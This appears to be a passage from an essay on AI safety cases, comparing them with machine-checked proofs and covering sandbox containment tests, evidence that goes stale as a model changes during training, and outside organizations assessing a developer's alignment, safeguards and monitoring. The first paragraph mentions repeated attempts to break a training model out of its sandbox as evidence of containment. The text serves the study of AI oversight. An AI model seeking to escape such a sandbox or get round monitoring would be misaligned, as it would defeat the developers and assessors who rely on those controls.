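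A safety case might argue, for example, that a model in training can't reach the internet. The developer could describe the sandbox that contains the model and report that repeated attempts to break out of it had failed. This would be good evidence, but it wouldn't prove that there is no way out, so a reader would have to judge how thorough the attempts were. With a proof checker, the reader doesn't have to make such a judgment once the premises are fixed.

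A safety case, however, can defend the premises that a proof assumes. It can explain why the sensor on B is trustworthy, who maintains it, and why the designers believe the interlock can't jam. The two methods work well together because a proof can establish that the robot is safe according to the world model, and the safety case can give the reasons for believing the model and for choosing that specification.

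The evidence in a safety case can also become outdated. A model changes during training, so a test of last week's version, like the check of Oma's first draft, may not apply to the current one. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before a run continues, as well as before it starts, would help with this. By Alglave and Cousot's standard, a safety case should also state which changes to the model or its safeguards would invalidate each piece of evidence.

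Anyone with enough computing power can recheck a Lean proof, but much of the evidence in a developer's safety case is held inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announces a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Everyone else will have to rely on what the assessors can see and publish.
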